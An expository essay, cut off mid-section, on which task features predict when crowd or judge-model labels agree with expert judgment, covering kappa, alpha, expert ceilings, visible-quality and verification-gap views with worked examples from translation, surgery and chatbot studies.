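# Which task features predict when cheap feedback labels agree with expert judgment

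## What agreement with experts means and what counts as predicting it

Cheap labels are judgments of quality or correctness that crowd workers, other non-experts or AI models supply in place of expert judgments. Developers of AI systems need many labels, both in training, where labels on a model's answers determine which behaviour is reinforced, and in evaluation, where they determine which of two systems is judged better. An expert judgment is the verdict of someone with recognised training in the task's domain and adequate time. It would usually be the better label, but *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, describes expert annotation as costly, slow and hard to apply at the volume that AI development now needs. Developers therefore use paid workers on crowdsourcing platforms and judge models, which are language models prompted or trained to score or compare outputs.

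Thirteen studies in the healthcare review compared judge models with experts by raw agreement, and the results ranged from 66% to 96%. It would be useful to know, before paying any experts, whether a new task will fall near the top or bottom of that range. Several task features are supposed to predict this. Testing them requires defining "agreement", because the word covers several quantities, and one can be high while another is low.

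### One reply, three labels

A user writes that a friend cancelled dinner and must therefore have been faking the friendship for years. A language model, prompted to answer as a close friend would, replies warmly and adds that the friend who cancelled has finally shown their true colours. Is that a good reply?

The exchange is invented, but in *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had all three kinds of rater assess replies like this. Their rubric, a written list of criteria, covers nine behaviours. Three of them make up an endorsement score: agreeing with the user's moral view of other people, agreeing with the user's account of why things happened, and increasing the emotional intensity. Raters mark each behaviour as present or absent and rate the severity of those present from 1 to 4.

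The crowd label is the majority vote of about three adults on the platform Prolific on whether a behaviour is present in a reply. For the judge-model label, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5 each score the reply on the rubric. The expert label comes from two clinically trained raters from a university counselling programme, who worked separately and did not see the judge models' scores.

The two experts coded 60 replies, and on 30 occasions both marked an endorsement behaviour as present. The crowd majority caught 18 of those 30. The judge models' endorsement scores matched the average of the two experts with a kappa of 0.63 for one model and 0.65 for the other (kappa is an agreement score on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The two experts matched each other at only 0.40, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.64. Because of how the measures work, Chi and colleagues warn against concluding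 that the models understood endorsement better than the counsellors understood one another.

### Measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. When one label dominates, a rater can score high without judging the items at all. If experts accept 90 of 100 answers and reject 10, a rater who accepts all 100 without reading them agrees with the experts on 90%.

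Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With p_o for the observed share of matches and p_e for the share that two raters would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

In the example, the chance that both accept is 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.9, and the chance that both reject is 0.1 × 0 = 0. So p_e and p_o are both 0.9, kappa is zero, and the rater's labels add no information. Raw agreement can also exceed kappa in real data. One dataset in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* shows 80% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three language models annotated the same medical answers, and in one category nearly every label was "false". The models agreed on most answers in that category, but their low kappa gave little evidence that they could identify the same exceptions.

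Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

The expected disagreement comes from pooling everyone's labels. In the 100-answer example, the pool holds 190 "accept" labels and 10 "reject" labels. Two labels drawn from it at random would differ about 9.5% of the time, but the raters actually differ on 10% of the answers. Alpha is therefore about −0.05, slightly worse than chance.

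Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, object that kappa takes each rater's own labelling habits as the baseline, so a systematic disagreement about how often to use a label can raise the score. Alpha also handles missing labels and any number of raters, which suits crowd work, where each worker labels only a few items. And it can give partial credit for near misses on a rating scale. For five observers' ratings of 40 newspaper articles on a four-point scale, Hayes and Krippendorff got an alpha of 0.76 when small disagreements counted less than large ones, and 0.48 when all disagreements counted equally. Weighted kappa, which Chi and colleagues used, gives similar partial credit. Comparisons across studies often treat weighted and unweighted kappas of 0.6 as equivalent, though they represent different levels of agreement.

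Rank correlation measures only whether two raters put items in the same order. Spearman's coefficient correlates the two raters' rankings. Kendall's tau is the share of item pairs that the raters order alike minus the share they order oppositely. Neither detects a shift in level, so a rater who scores every answer exactly one point higher than the expert has a perfect rank correlation but never matches the expert's score. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, found that crowd workers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of 21 questions about supportive conversations. Ordinary correlation between scores also misses such shifts. Of the 54 judge models in *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 reached a correlation of 0.80 with human ratings, but only 27 of those stayed in the top tier when agreement was measured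 with kappa.

### The expert ceiling

Experts disagree with one another, so cheap labels are usually judged against the level at which experts agree, called the expert ceiling. In *PRBench* (2025), a set of professional tasks with expert-written rubrics, the better judge models agreed with experts at a kappa of about 0.60, which is close to the 0.59 between two experts.

For correlations there is an exact account of the limit, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman in 1904. Call a rater's reliability the share of the variation in their scores that would reappear if they, or someone just like them, rated the items again. Noise in either rater shrinks the correlation between them:

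observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of rater 1 × reliability of rater 2)

Because the true correlation cannot exceed 1, the observed correlation cannot be expected to exceed the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) applies this bound to a model's predictions of human ratings. If the expert's reliability is 0.49 and the judge model's is 0.81, the bound is √(0.49 × 0.81) = 0.63, even if the judge model tracks exactly what the expert is trying to measure.

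The same formula explains how a judge model can agree with experts better than they agree with each other. Two experts with reliabilities of 0.49 would correlate at 0.49, but the judge model could correlate at 0.63 with either of them because its judgments are less noisy. A similar effect may explain a result in *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial product. Two judge models agreed with individual experts at average kappas of 0.59 and 0.55, compared with 0.48 between pairs of experts.

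Averaging has a similar effect, and it explains the counsellor result. Chi and colleagues compared each judge model with the mean of two experts, which is less noisy than either expert's ratings. Treating the experts' 0.40 as a reliability is a rough but fair use of a weighted kappa. The standard formula for averages then gives their mean a reliability of about 0.57, so a perfectly consistent rater could reach about 0.76 agreement with it. The judge models reached 0.63 and 0.65, below that limit. Using 0.40 as the ceiling also makes the crowd look better than it was. The average lay rating matched the expert average at 0.41, even though the crowd majority had missed 12 clear cases of the behaviour in 30.

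So a reported ceiling needs to specify whose ratings are being compared. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 raters of language learners' fluency together formed a consensus with a reliability of 0.979, which puts the theoretical maximum at 0.99. One trained rater reached only about 0.62 against that consensus, yet either 0.99 or 0.62 could be reported as "human level". *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) estimates the correlation that a perfect predictor would reach with a given set of noisy ratings, which helps to distinguish a weak model from unreliable ratings. The rule for combining experts' judgments can also matter more than the judge model does. In one study in the healthcare review, a judge model agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on only 51%.

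The formula assumes that each rater's noise averages out on every item and that the two raters' errors are independent (*Measured or Real?*, 2026). If polished prose misleads both a crowd worker and a hurried expert, their shared error raises the observed correlation, and the bound no longer holds. Dividing by a poorly estimated reliability can also produce impossible correlations. In that paper's test on scores for training images, the estimated "true" correlation was above 1 for 70 of 100 image classes.

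A low ceiling can also leave a comparison without a verdict. The Redpine evaluation set minimum alphas of 0.80 and 0.667 for its two labelling questions before anyone could call a judge model adequate. The experts themselves scored 0.53 and 0.49, so the evaluation drew no conclusion about adequacy, which seems the right call. (Whether every item even has a single correct label is in dispute, as Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*.)

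### Single items, systems and whole tasks

A judge model can agree with experts more often than another on single answers and still be worse at identifying which system they prefer. Suppose experts compare systems A and B on 100 questions and prefer A on 60. One judge model agrees with them on 70 questions, and its errors are spread evenly, reversing 18 of A's 60 wins and 12 of A's 40 losses. A still wins, 54 to 46. A second judge model agrees with the experts on 85 questions, but all 15 of its errors go against A, which loses 45 to 55. The second judge picks the wrong system despite its higher agreement on single answers (a kappa of about 0.71 against 0.39), because its errors add up, while most of the first judge's errors cancel out in the total.

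Han and Kim (2026) measured both levels on the same data in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*. They had five judge models re-judge 4,000 contests from Chatbot Arena, a public site where a user reads answers from two anonymous systems and votes for one.

| Judge model | Kappa with the user's vote | Kendall's tau between rankings of nine systems |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 |
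| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 |

Haiku's kappa was 0.27, low enough to disqualify most raters, but its ranking differed from the voters' ranking on only two of the 36 possible pairs of systems. Each reference label is one vote by one user, not an expert, so voter noise must account for part of the low kappas. The judge models could also declare ties, which always counted as mismatches because the votes in the sample could not be ties. The two columns rise together, so agreement on items was some guide to agreement on rankings, but five judge models and nine systems are limited evidence. Some errors were also one-sided, with Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite all favouring systems from their own provider more than the voters did.

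Which level of agreement matters depends on how the labels are used. A leaderboard only needs the order of systems, but training on AI feedback uses labels one at a time, so good agreement on average doesn't make them reliable enough for training. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) reports that judge models agreed with one another at a correlation of 0.99 on the ranking of 32 models but 0.72 on single answers, and concludes that the higher figure is a poor guide to the quality of training rewards. Both figures measure agreement among judge models only, and their agreement with experts could be lower.

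The comparison of whole tasks treats each task as one data point and is meant to explain why cheap labels match experts better on some tasks than on others. A useful task feature has to predict agreement at this level. In a small example from Kumar and colleagues, three experts, crowd workers and judge models answered 21 rating questions about 200 conversations. On questions where the experts agreed more with each other, the judge model also tended to agree more with the experts. Across the 21 questions, the kappa among experts and the kappa between the judge model and the experts correlated at 0.67. For crowd workers, the correlation was 0.17. Several questions are near-synonyms (such as whether the reply made the person feel validated, affirmed or accepted), so the effective sample is smaller than 21. Still, the result suggests that something that predicts agreement for one kind of cheap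 rater may predict it poorly for another. Likewise, a feature that identifies the tasks where judge models misread single answers need not identify the tasks where they rank systems wrongly.

### Three kinds of prediction

Forecasting agreement on a task means predicting, before seeing any of its expert labels, how closely cheap labels will agree with expert judgment. Claims to predict agreement rest on three kinds of information, only two of which can be used to make a forecast.

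A prediction made from the task description alone counts as a forecast. It uses what anyone can state about the task beforehand, which is what the outputs are, what a rater must check, and what knowledge the check requires. A forecast can also use a rule fitted to expert labels from other tasks, such as one fitted to twenty old tasks and then applied to a new one. Explaining the results of those twenty tasks with a feature chosen after seeing them does not count as a forecast.

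A prediction from cheap labels alone also counts. Someone can collect labels from crowd workers or judge models first, then look for warning signs, such as disagreement among them or verdicts that flip when the order of the answers changes. Han and Kim found that conclusions shared by two judge models from different providers were right more often than those of a single judge model, with average precision of 0.90 against 0.80. But the whole gain came from filtering out the mistakes of GPT-6 Luna, and a developer without human votes could not have known that Luna was the weak one. Judge models can also agree because they share a mistake. When three judge models each picked a winner, all three went against the user's vote in 15.8% of contests, compared with the 3.5% that independent errors would have produced. Han and Kim add that an eccentric voter would produce the same pattern as a shared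 bias.

A prediction from a small expert sample takes a measurement from the part of the task experts have already labelled and extends it to the rest, so it does not count as a forecast in advance. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask for at least three human annotators on 50 to 100 items, which many projects can afford. The 0.67 from Kumar and colleagues is not a forecast in advance either, because nobody knows how well experts agree on a question until several of them have answered it.

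Five task features are the main candidates for a forecast from the description alone:

- Visible quality: cheap labels should match expert judgment when whatever makes an output good or bad shows on its surface.
- The generation-verification gap: they should match when checking an answer is much easier than producing one.
- The knowledge needed to spot errors: they should match when a rater can find the mistakes without specialist training.
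- Subjectivity: they should match less as the right label depends more on the rater's own taste or values.
- The frequency of plausible errors: they should match less as outputs contain more mistakes that a non-expert reader would probably accept as correct.

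## The view that agreement follows visible quality

On the visible-quality view, crowd workers and judge models label outputs mostly by the aspects of quality that anyone can see, such as fluency, organisation, detail and confidence. Their labels therefore agree with expert judgment on tasks where experts reward the same things. When experts judge something else, such as whether a dose is correct, cheap labels agree with them only to the extent that good-looking answers also tend to have correct doses.

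Raters could rely on visible quality without being careless. Noticing a clumsy sentence takes no extra time, while checking a fact can take several minutes, and a crowd worker who earns a fixed fee per item has little reason to check. Fluent answers are also often better, so judging by fluency works fairly well. A judge model has no financial incentive to skip checks, but it learned from text and ratings that people produced, so it could easily have picked up the same habits. Visible quality would also be convenient for forecasting agreement, because a developer can assess it before any expert sees the outputs.

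### A model of visible and hidden quality

Let S be an output's visible quality and H its hidden quality, each scaled to have a variance of 1, and let r be the correlation between them across outputs. Suppose the expert's score is aS + bH, where a and b are the weights the expert gives to each part, and the cheap rater sees only S. The covariance of S with the expert's score is a + br, and the variance of the expert's score is a² + b² + 2abr. The correlation between the two raters is therefore

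(a + br) / √(a² + b² + 2abr)

An expert who cares somewhat more about hidden quality might have a = 0.6 and b = 0.8. If S and H are unrelated, the cheap rater's correlation with the expert is 0.60. If r is 0.5, the correlation rises to about 0.82, although the rater still knows nothing about H. If outputs with higher visible quality tend to have lower hidden quality (r = −0.5), the correlation drops to about 0.28.

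Agreement can also fall when outputs improve. Suppose r is 0 and a new generation of systems all write well, so the standard deviation of S shrinks from 1 to 0.5 while H varies as much as before. The correlation falls from 0.60 to 0.35, and at a standard deviation of 0.2 it is 0.15. The task, the rater and the expert are all the same as before, but the outputs no longer differ much in the one respect the rater can see. (Real raters are also noisy, and their noise doesn't shrink along with S, so the actual fall should be steeper.)

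*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) reports an experiment that comes close to varying r directly. Judge models compared answers to questions about images. In the original data, the more informative answer was the wrong choice 32% of the time, and the judge models scored above 65%. After the researchers rebalanced the data so that the more informative answer was wrong half the time, the models' accuracy fell to slightly above guessing. Always choosing the more informative answer would have scored 68% and then 50%, close to the judge models' results.

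### Assertive answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, deliberately varied the style of model answers. Five language models of the time summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions, in some runs with an instruction, hidden from the raters, to sound cautious, authoritative, simple or complex. One group of crowd workers then scored overall quality from 1 to 5, another marked specific errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex each text was. Because the instructions might also have changed the number of actual errors, the researchers checked 300 outputs themselves.

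| Hidden instruction | Factual errors marked by the crowd | Factual errors marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowd workers marked too few factual errors in every condition, by about 5 percentage points for cautious answers and 22 for authoritative ones. Overall quality scores correlated with assertiveness at 0.68 and with complexity at 0.53, although Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that good answers may simply sound more assertive. In a separate experiment, refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score the most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Unlike refusals, which are obvious, factual errors take work to find, even for workers instructed to look facts up.

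The complexity results fit the view less well. The researchers found fewer factual errors in complex text than in simple text, but crowd workers marked them at nearly the same rate in both. The repetition results are more surprising, because a reader needs no outside knowledge to notice repetition. The researchers found it in 15.2% of the complex answers, while crowd workers marked it in 3.2%. Readers can miss a flaw that is on the page, which is a problem for a view that treats visibility as a property of the output alone.

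The "experts" here were the researchers who wrote the paper, and they knew what they were testing. They checked about 60 outputs per condition, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% amounts to two or three answers. The gap between the crowd and the researchers is much too large to dismiss as a difference of a few answers.

### Crowd workers and professional translators

Translation allows a closer test, because professionals can mark each error and separate fluency from accuracy. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) describes an older comparison, covering 11 languages, in which crowd workers scored machine translations higher than professionals did on both fluency and accuracy. More lenient scoring alone would not change how the translations rank.

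Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, did look at rankings. They took news translations from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual conference that compares translation systems, and had professional translators mark the errors in each segment. A major error usually cost 5 points and a minor one 1 point. Separately, crowd workers and a second group of professionals scored the same segments on an identical scale from 0 to 6, the crowd once per segment and the professionals three times. Each language pair had ten "systems", including two or three human translations. The published scores give these comparisons on the 0 to 6 scale:

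| | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of systems, out of 45, that the crowd and professionals ordered oppositely | 3 | 17 |
| Professionals' ranks for the human translations | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Crowd's ranks for the same translations | 1, 2, 5 | 2, 7 |
| Gap between the best and worst machine system in the professionals' scores | 0.63 | 0.14 |

The crowd got the English–German order nearly right. For Chinese–English, it ranked a machine system first and one of the two human translations seventh, behind five machine systems.

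The visible-quality model can explain part of the contrast. The Chinese–English machine systems were almost equally good, so raters had only small differences to judge by. Fluency also predicted accuracy less well there. Ranking the systems by professionally marked fluency errors instead of accuracy errors reverses 9 of the 45 system pairs in Chinese–English and only 3 in English–German. This is consistent with a lower r in Chinese–English, although two language pairs can't establish a pattern.

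The human translation in seventh place is harder to explain. The professionals rated both human translations above every machine system on fluency as well as accuracy, so a crowd that tracked fluency should have put them at the top. Instead, the crowd's ranking differs from the professionals' fluency ranking on 15 of the 45 pairs. Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowd workers prefer literal translations because they are easier to check. If so, the crowd was responding to a visible property other than what experts mean by fluency. Some of the disagreement may also have been noise, since each segment had only one crowd rating.

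More recent work on English–Russian translation shows how much of this depends on the time annotators take. For *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026), 13 professional linguists annotated eight translations of each text from WMT's 2024 round. The linguists found 4.66 errors per segment and spent a median of 6.3 minutes on each. In-house raters with good English but no required translation training found 3.34 errors and spent 2.5 minutes, while WMT's own annotators found 0.65 and spent 34 seconds. The in-house raters found far more errors than WMT's annotators under the same protocol, so formal training in translation can't account for most of the gap between the linguists and WMT.

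The linguists also found 3.00 errors per segment in grammar, style and other matters of form, which are supposed to be the visible errors. That is over four times the number of errors of all kinds that WMT's annotators marked. Yet on overall scores, both groups of non-linguists ordered only 3 of the 28 pairs of systems differently from the linguists, and all three groups agreed on the bottom three systems. The WMT scores couldn't statistically separate seven of the eight systems, so some of the agreement near the top may be luck. Raters who miss most errors can still rank systems fairly well if they miss them at similar rates in every system.

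If agreement follows visible quality, judge models should match experts more often on fluency than on accuracy. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) had twelve language models compare pairs of English–Russian translations on each dimension, using the same prompt design. Six models matched the experts more often on fluency, five matched them more often on accuracy, and one did equally well on both. Claude Opus 4.6 picked the experts' preferred translation 70.7% of the time for fluency and 68.3% for accuracy, about as often as another expert did (70.0% and 67.3%). On a combined score based on marked errors, experts matched one another on 75.3% of pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched them on 74.7%, and bilingual raters without translation training matched them on 65% to 68%.

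The visibility of an error doesn't predict whether judge models will miss it either. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compared where four models and several human annotators marked errors, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. For mistranslations, the standard example of a hidden error, F1 was 0.32 to 0.37 between models and humans and 0.37 between humans. For punctuation errors, which are about as visible as errors get, it was only 0.02 to 0.06 between models and humans, compared with 0.28 between humans. The models were mid-sized or older, and two of the four ran with reasoning switched off, so stronger models might do better on both kinds of error.

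The same study does support the argument about equally fluent outputs. As translation systems improve, small errors increasingly decide which one is better, and the four models were worst at those, with F1 scores of 0.12 to 0.17 on minor errors against 0.33 between humans. (The paper also cites earlier evidence that judge models correlate better with non-experts than with experts, which fits the visible-quality view.)

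Two kinds of cheap rater can reach opposite judgments of the same text's visible quality. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine", but readers still prefer human translations* (Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues, 2026), 15 avid readers compared published human translations of novels with machine versions. They judged the English text alone, so they could assess only its visible quality. They preferred the human translation in 522 of 772 side-by-side comparisons of short passages. After reading long excerpts in full, they preferred it in 19 of 30 comparisons, a margin that could be due to chance. All the automatic metrics and judge models tested favoured the machine versions. No translators rated the texts, so the study doesn't show whether the readers or the automatic raters were right.

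### Surgical skill on video

Surgical video should suit this view well, because the camera records the movements that an expert would assess. *Spatial-temporal attention for video-based assessment of intraoperative surgical skill* notes that such videos hold much of the information an assessor needs. According to *Educational value of surgical telementoring*, surgeons who score worse on video also have more complications. The same review describes the standard rating scales as reliable when used by either surgeons or crowd workers, which is roughly what one would expect if skill is mostly visible.

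Results from individual studies are less consistent. In *Crowd-sourced and expert video assessment in minimally invasive esophagectomy*, two expert surgeons and more than 30 crowd workers scored each of 64 clips from eight operations on the oesophagus. They used a general scale for keyhole surgery, which covers skills such as dexterity and care with tissue. The experts also scored the full videos on a scale made for this particular operation. Correlations between the general and procedure-specific scores ranged from −0.04 to 0.76. Fewer than 75% of the researchers' predictions, which included correlations with blood loss and operating time, were correct. With only eight operations, correlations of up to about 0.7 in either direction can arise by chance, so the range shows little about which parts of the operation the general scale captures.

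A layperson can see whether a surgeon's hands are steady, but not whether they are cutting into the wrong layer. If the expert is judging general handling, a is large and crowd labels could be good. If the expert is judging whether the surgeon took the right steps for this operation, b is large and crowd labels are less likely to be good, even for the same video.

The expert ratings are also a weaker standard than they appear. *Laypersons versus experienced surgeons in assessing simulated robot-assisted radical prostatectomy* relied on two surgeons, whose reliability was 0.61, partly because one scored several points lower than the other. If that figure is the reliability of their average, even a perfectly consistent rater would reach only about 0.78 agreement with that average. The surgeons also saw only the first five minutes of each video, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the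 laypeople had understood the individual parts of the scale.

### Length and style

Length is the easiest surface property to measure, but longer answers are often better. Judge models' preference for them could therefore reflect quality, although it is often cited as proof that the models grade by appearance. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested the effects of length and completeness separately, by comparing an answer with a version padded with filler and a complete answer with a truncated one. Three judge models preferred the padded answer on balance, while Claude leaned slightly against it. All four nearly always chose the complete answer over the truncated one, with accuracies from 88% to 100%, so they could recognise completeness.

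The size of the bias depends on the rater, so a description of the task is not enough to predict it. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compares judge models with humans on the same responses. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer responses by 11.3 percentage points more than the humans did, and Llama 3.3 70B by 9.9 points more, while two small models favoured them about 2 points less.

People also don't simply pick the longer answer. *JudgmentBench* (2026) generated outputs at several intended levels of quality, and the better output was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons. Raters going by length alone would have chosen the better output almost every time, but the human raters chose it 66.9% of the time. The researchers later had raters judge the pairs again with the lengths reversed, but concluded that this still could not separate length bias from real differences in substance.

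Judges with a rubric seem to reward length only when it adds relevant content. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six judge models graded answers against written criteria. Within a single question, length and score correlated at 0.60 to 0.74, which could suggest a strong length bias, but the longer answers also covered more of the criteria. One model's answers were more than twice as long as another's, yet their average scores were almost the same, at 0.868 for the longer and 0.875 for the shorter. The extra length between these two models was mostly a matter of style, and the judges did not reward it. On the same set of questions, S was therefore a good guide to H when comparing answers to one question, but not when comparing the two models.

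It can also be misleading. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) finds that in pairwise comparisons of clinical answers, the preferred answers were systematically longer, and preference was negatively associated with the safety parts of a rubric. In the model, this corresponds to r below zero.

### Estimating visibility before the labels arrive

To forecast agreement with the model, a developer would need a, b, r and the spread of S. The developer has the best chance of estimating a and b. A rubric that gives 80% of its points for factual accuracy and 20% for clarity is decent evidence of what experts will reward, if they follow it. They may not, since they also judge fluent prose more kindly than clumsy prose, and a developer would need some expert labels to measure that effect.

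The correlation r is the bigger obstacle. Measuring it requires knowing H, which is what the experts are hired to find out. It also isn't fixed for a task. Freitag and colleagues had professionals mark errors in translated news for two language pairs, and the crowd ranked 3 pairs of systems in the opposite order from the professionals in one and 17 in the other. Training can also shift r, because a system trained on cheap labels is rewarded for looking better, whether or not it is better. Hosking and colleagues found early signs of this in Llama 2, which sounded more assertive than other models at the same quality score, although the models differed in other ways too.

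Some of the work can be done without experts. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) describes a benchmark that varies features such as length, emotional tone and the amount of specific detail while trying to keep quality fixed, then checks whether a judge model's preference changes. A developer could run the same kind of test on a new task to learn how strongly the judge model responds to each feature, but would not learn whether experts respond to it too.

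The spread of S is the only quantity that a developer can estimate from the outputs, for instance by comparing their length, structure and grammar. If a new batch looks much more uniform than the one on which someone last measured agreement, and hidden quality still varies as before, the model gives a reason to expect lower agreement. Estimating how much lower requires a value for r.

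## The view that agreement follows how much easier checking is than producing

On some tasks, a cheap rater can clearly learn about hidden quality, contrary to what the visible-quality model assumes. A Sudoku puzzle can take an hour to solve, but anyone can check the finished grid in a minute or two by looking for repeated digits, and neat handwriting won't hide them. The checking view generalises from cases like this, holding that a weaker or cheaper rater can still reach the expert's verdict where an answer is much easier to check than to produce.

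*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (Wei, 2025) gives the best-known statement of the underlying idea, that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. A team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but any layperson can quickly tell whether the site works. Other tasks take about as much work to check as to do, such as adding two 900-digit numbers. A few are harder to check than to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and a diet invented in seconds may take years to test. Wei adds that preparation can make checking easier. Anyone with an answer key can mark the final answer to a competition maths problem, and anyone with good test cases can check code without reading it.

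Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Other researchers apply the same idea to judge models. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Variation in Verification* that developers may be wasting money when they use the strongest available model as a verifier, because verifying is often easier than solving. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) consider the same possibility for mathematics in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, since a hard problem may take a frontier model to solve but not to check. Both groups then tested the idea.

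Wei lists five properties that make a task verifiable: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the check tracks quality closely, and it can rank solutions by quality. None of the five concerns how hard a solution is to produce. The fourth property is nearly the same as having a cheap label that agrees with experts, so it can't be used to predict that agreement.

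### Measuring the gap

Researchers who train models on their own filtered outputs have given the generation-verification gap a formal definition. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, start with a generator f, which writes answers, and a verifier g, which scores them. J(f) is the average quality of the generator's answers, for instance the share that are correct. The scores û_g then determine a weight w for each answer (the simplest weighting keeps answers above a threshold and drops the rest), and f[w(û_g)] stands for the reweighted answers. The gap is the improvement that the verifier's scores bring:

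gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

A second version, the relative gap, divides the improvement on each question by the room that was left for improvement, then averages over questions.

Suppose 40% of a generator's answers are correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 36 correct and 18 wrong, so filtering raises accuracy from 40% to about 67%. The gap is this gain in accuracy, about 0.267. The relative gap is the gain divided by the share of answers that were wrong before filtering, or 0.267 / 0.60 ≈ 0.44.

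If the same verifier is paired with a better generator, filtering raises accuracy only from 90% to 96%, and the gap falls to 0.06. Meanwhile, the verifier's raw agreement with the truth rises from 78% to 88%, and its kappa slips from 0.57 to 0.47. These figures change even though the verifier recognises right and wrong answers exactly as well as before. The measured gap therefore doesn't measure agreement. It isn't a task feature either, because it changes with the models and computing it requires knowing which answers are correct. A developer could describe only the informal feature beforehand, which is the difference in difficulty between producing and checking.

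### A puzzle and a trivia question

Song and colleagues measured the gap on a task where it should be large and on one where it should be almost zero. The first task was solving 288 four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. Solving Sudoku in general is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large puzzle in reasonable time, but checking a solution is easy at any size. For a four-by-four puzzle, a checker confirms that the solver kept the printed clues and that each of the 12 rows, columns and boxes contains the digits 1 to 4.

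For the small gap they used trivia questions from a dataset called Natural Questions. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Australia can't name it and can't tell whether "Sydney" is right. Models from the open Qwen-2 family answered both kinds of question and then verified their own answers:

| Model size (parameters) | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
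| 1.5 billion | 0.6% | 0.0 points | 13.9% | 0.0 points |
| 7 billion | 2.1% | −0.1 points | 29.1% | 0.8 points |
| 72 billion | 8.8% | 17.0 points | 41.5% | 0.3 points |

The trivia results were as expected. On Sudoku, filtering nearly tripled the largest model's accuracy but didn't improve the smaller models' accuracy, although the check was just as simple for them. Song and colleagues suspect that the small models couldn't reliably do even this much reasoning, and they acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the results.

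Later work complicates the finding on trivia. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) separates factual gaps from computational ones like Sudoku and aesthetic ones like recognising great prose. Davidson and colleagues taught eight open models invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. The models consistently learned to verify a fact before they could produce it, and for most of them the gap closed with further training. Some of the difference from Song's results may be explained by the choice of wrong answers. Song's models had to reject their own mistakes, while Davidson and colleagues supplied the false candidates, and they point out that "Banana" is much easier to reject as the capital of France than "London".

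### Whether the check is within the rater's reach

If we place the difficulty of producing an answer (P), the difficulty of checking it (C) and a rater's ability (k) on one rough scale, the gap between producing and checking is P − C. The rater can reach the right verdict if and only if k is at least C, regardless of P.

In Wei's own examples, agreement doesn't always follow the gap between producing and checking. Adding 900-digit numbers has almost no gap, yet a patient crowd worker could check the sum and agree with any mathematician. An Olympiad proof might have P = 10 and C = 7, a comfortable gap, but a crowd worker with k = 3 can't follow it and will have to judge it by its layout and confident tone, or guess. Agreement in the Instagram example also depends on what the expert is judging, because a layperson can see that photos load but not that the site stores passwords insecurely.

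If a check gets easier while producing stays equally hard, the gap between them widens, so evidence that easier checks improve agreement fits both accounts. Their predictions differ only when the difficulty of producing changes but checking stays equally hard, or when raters of different ability do the same check.

A checker also has less freedom than a producer, because the checker must judge whatever is submitted. For example, anyone asked for a program that eventually stops can write a single line, but no general method can determine for every submitted program whether it stops. The checker can make the task easier by rejecting anything unclear, but will then reject some correct answers that an expert would have accepted.

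### Solving and judging the same questions

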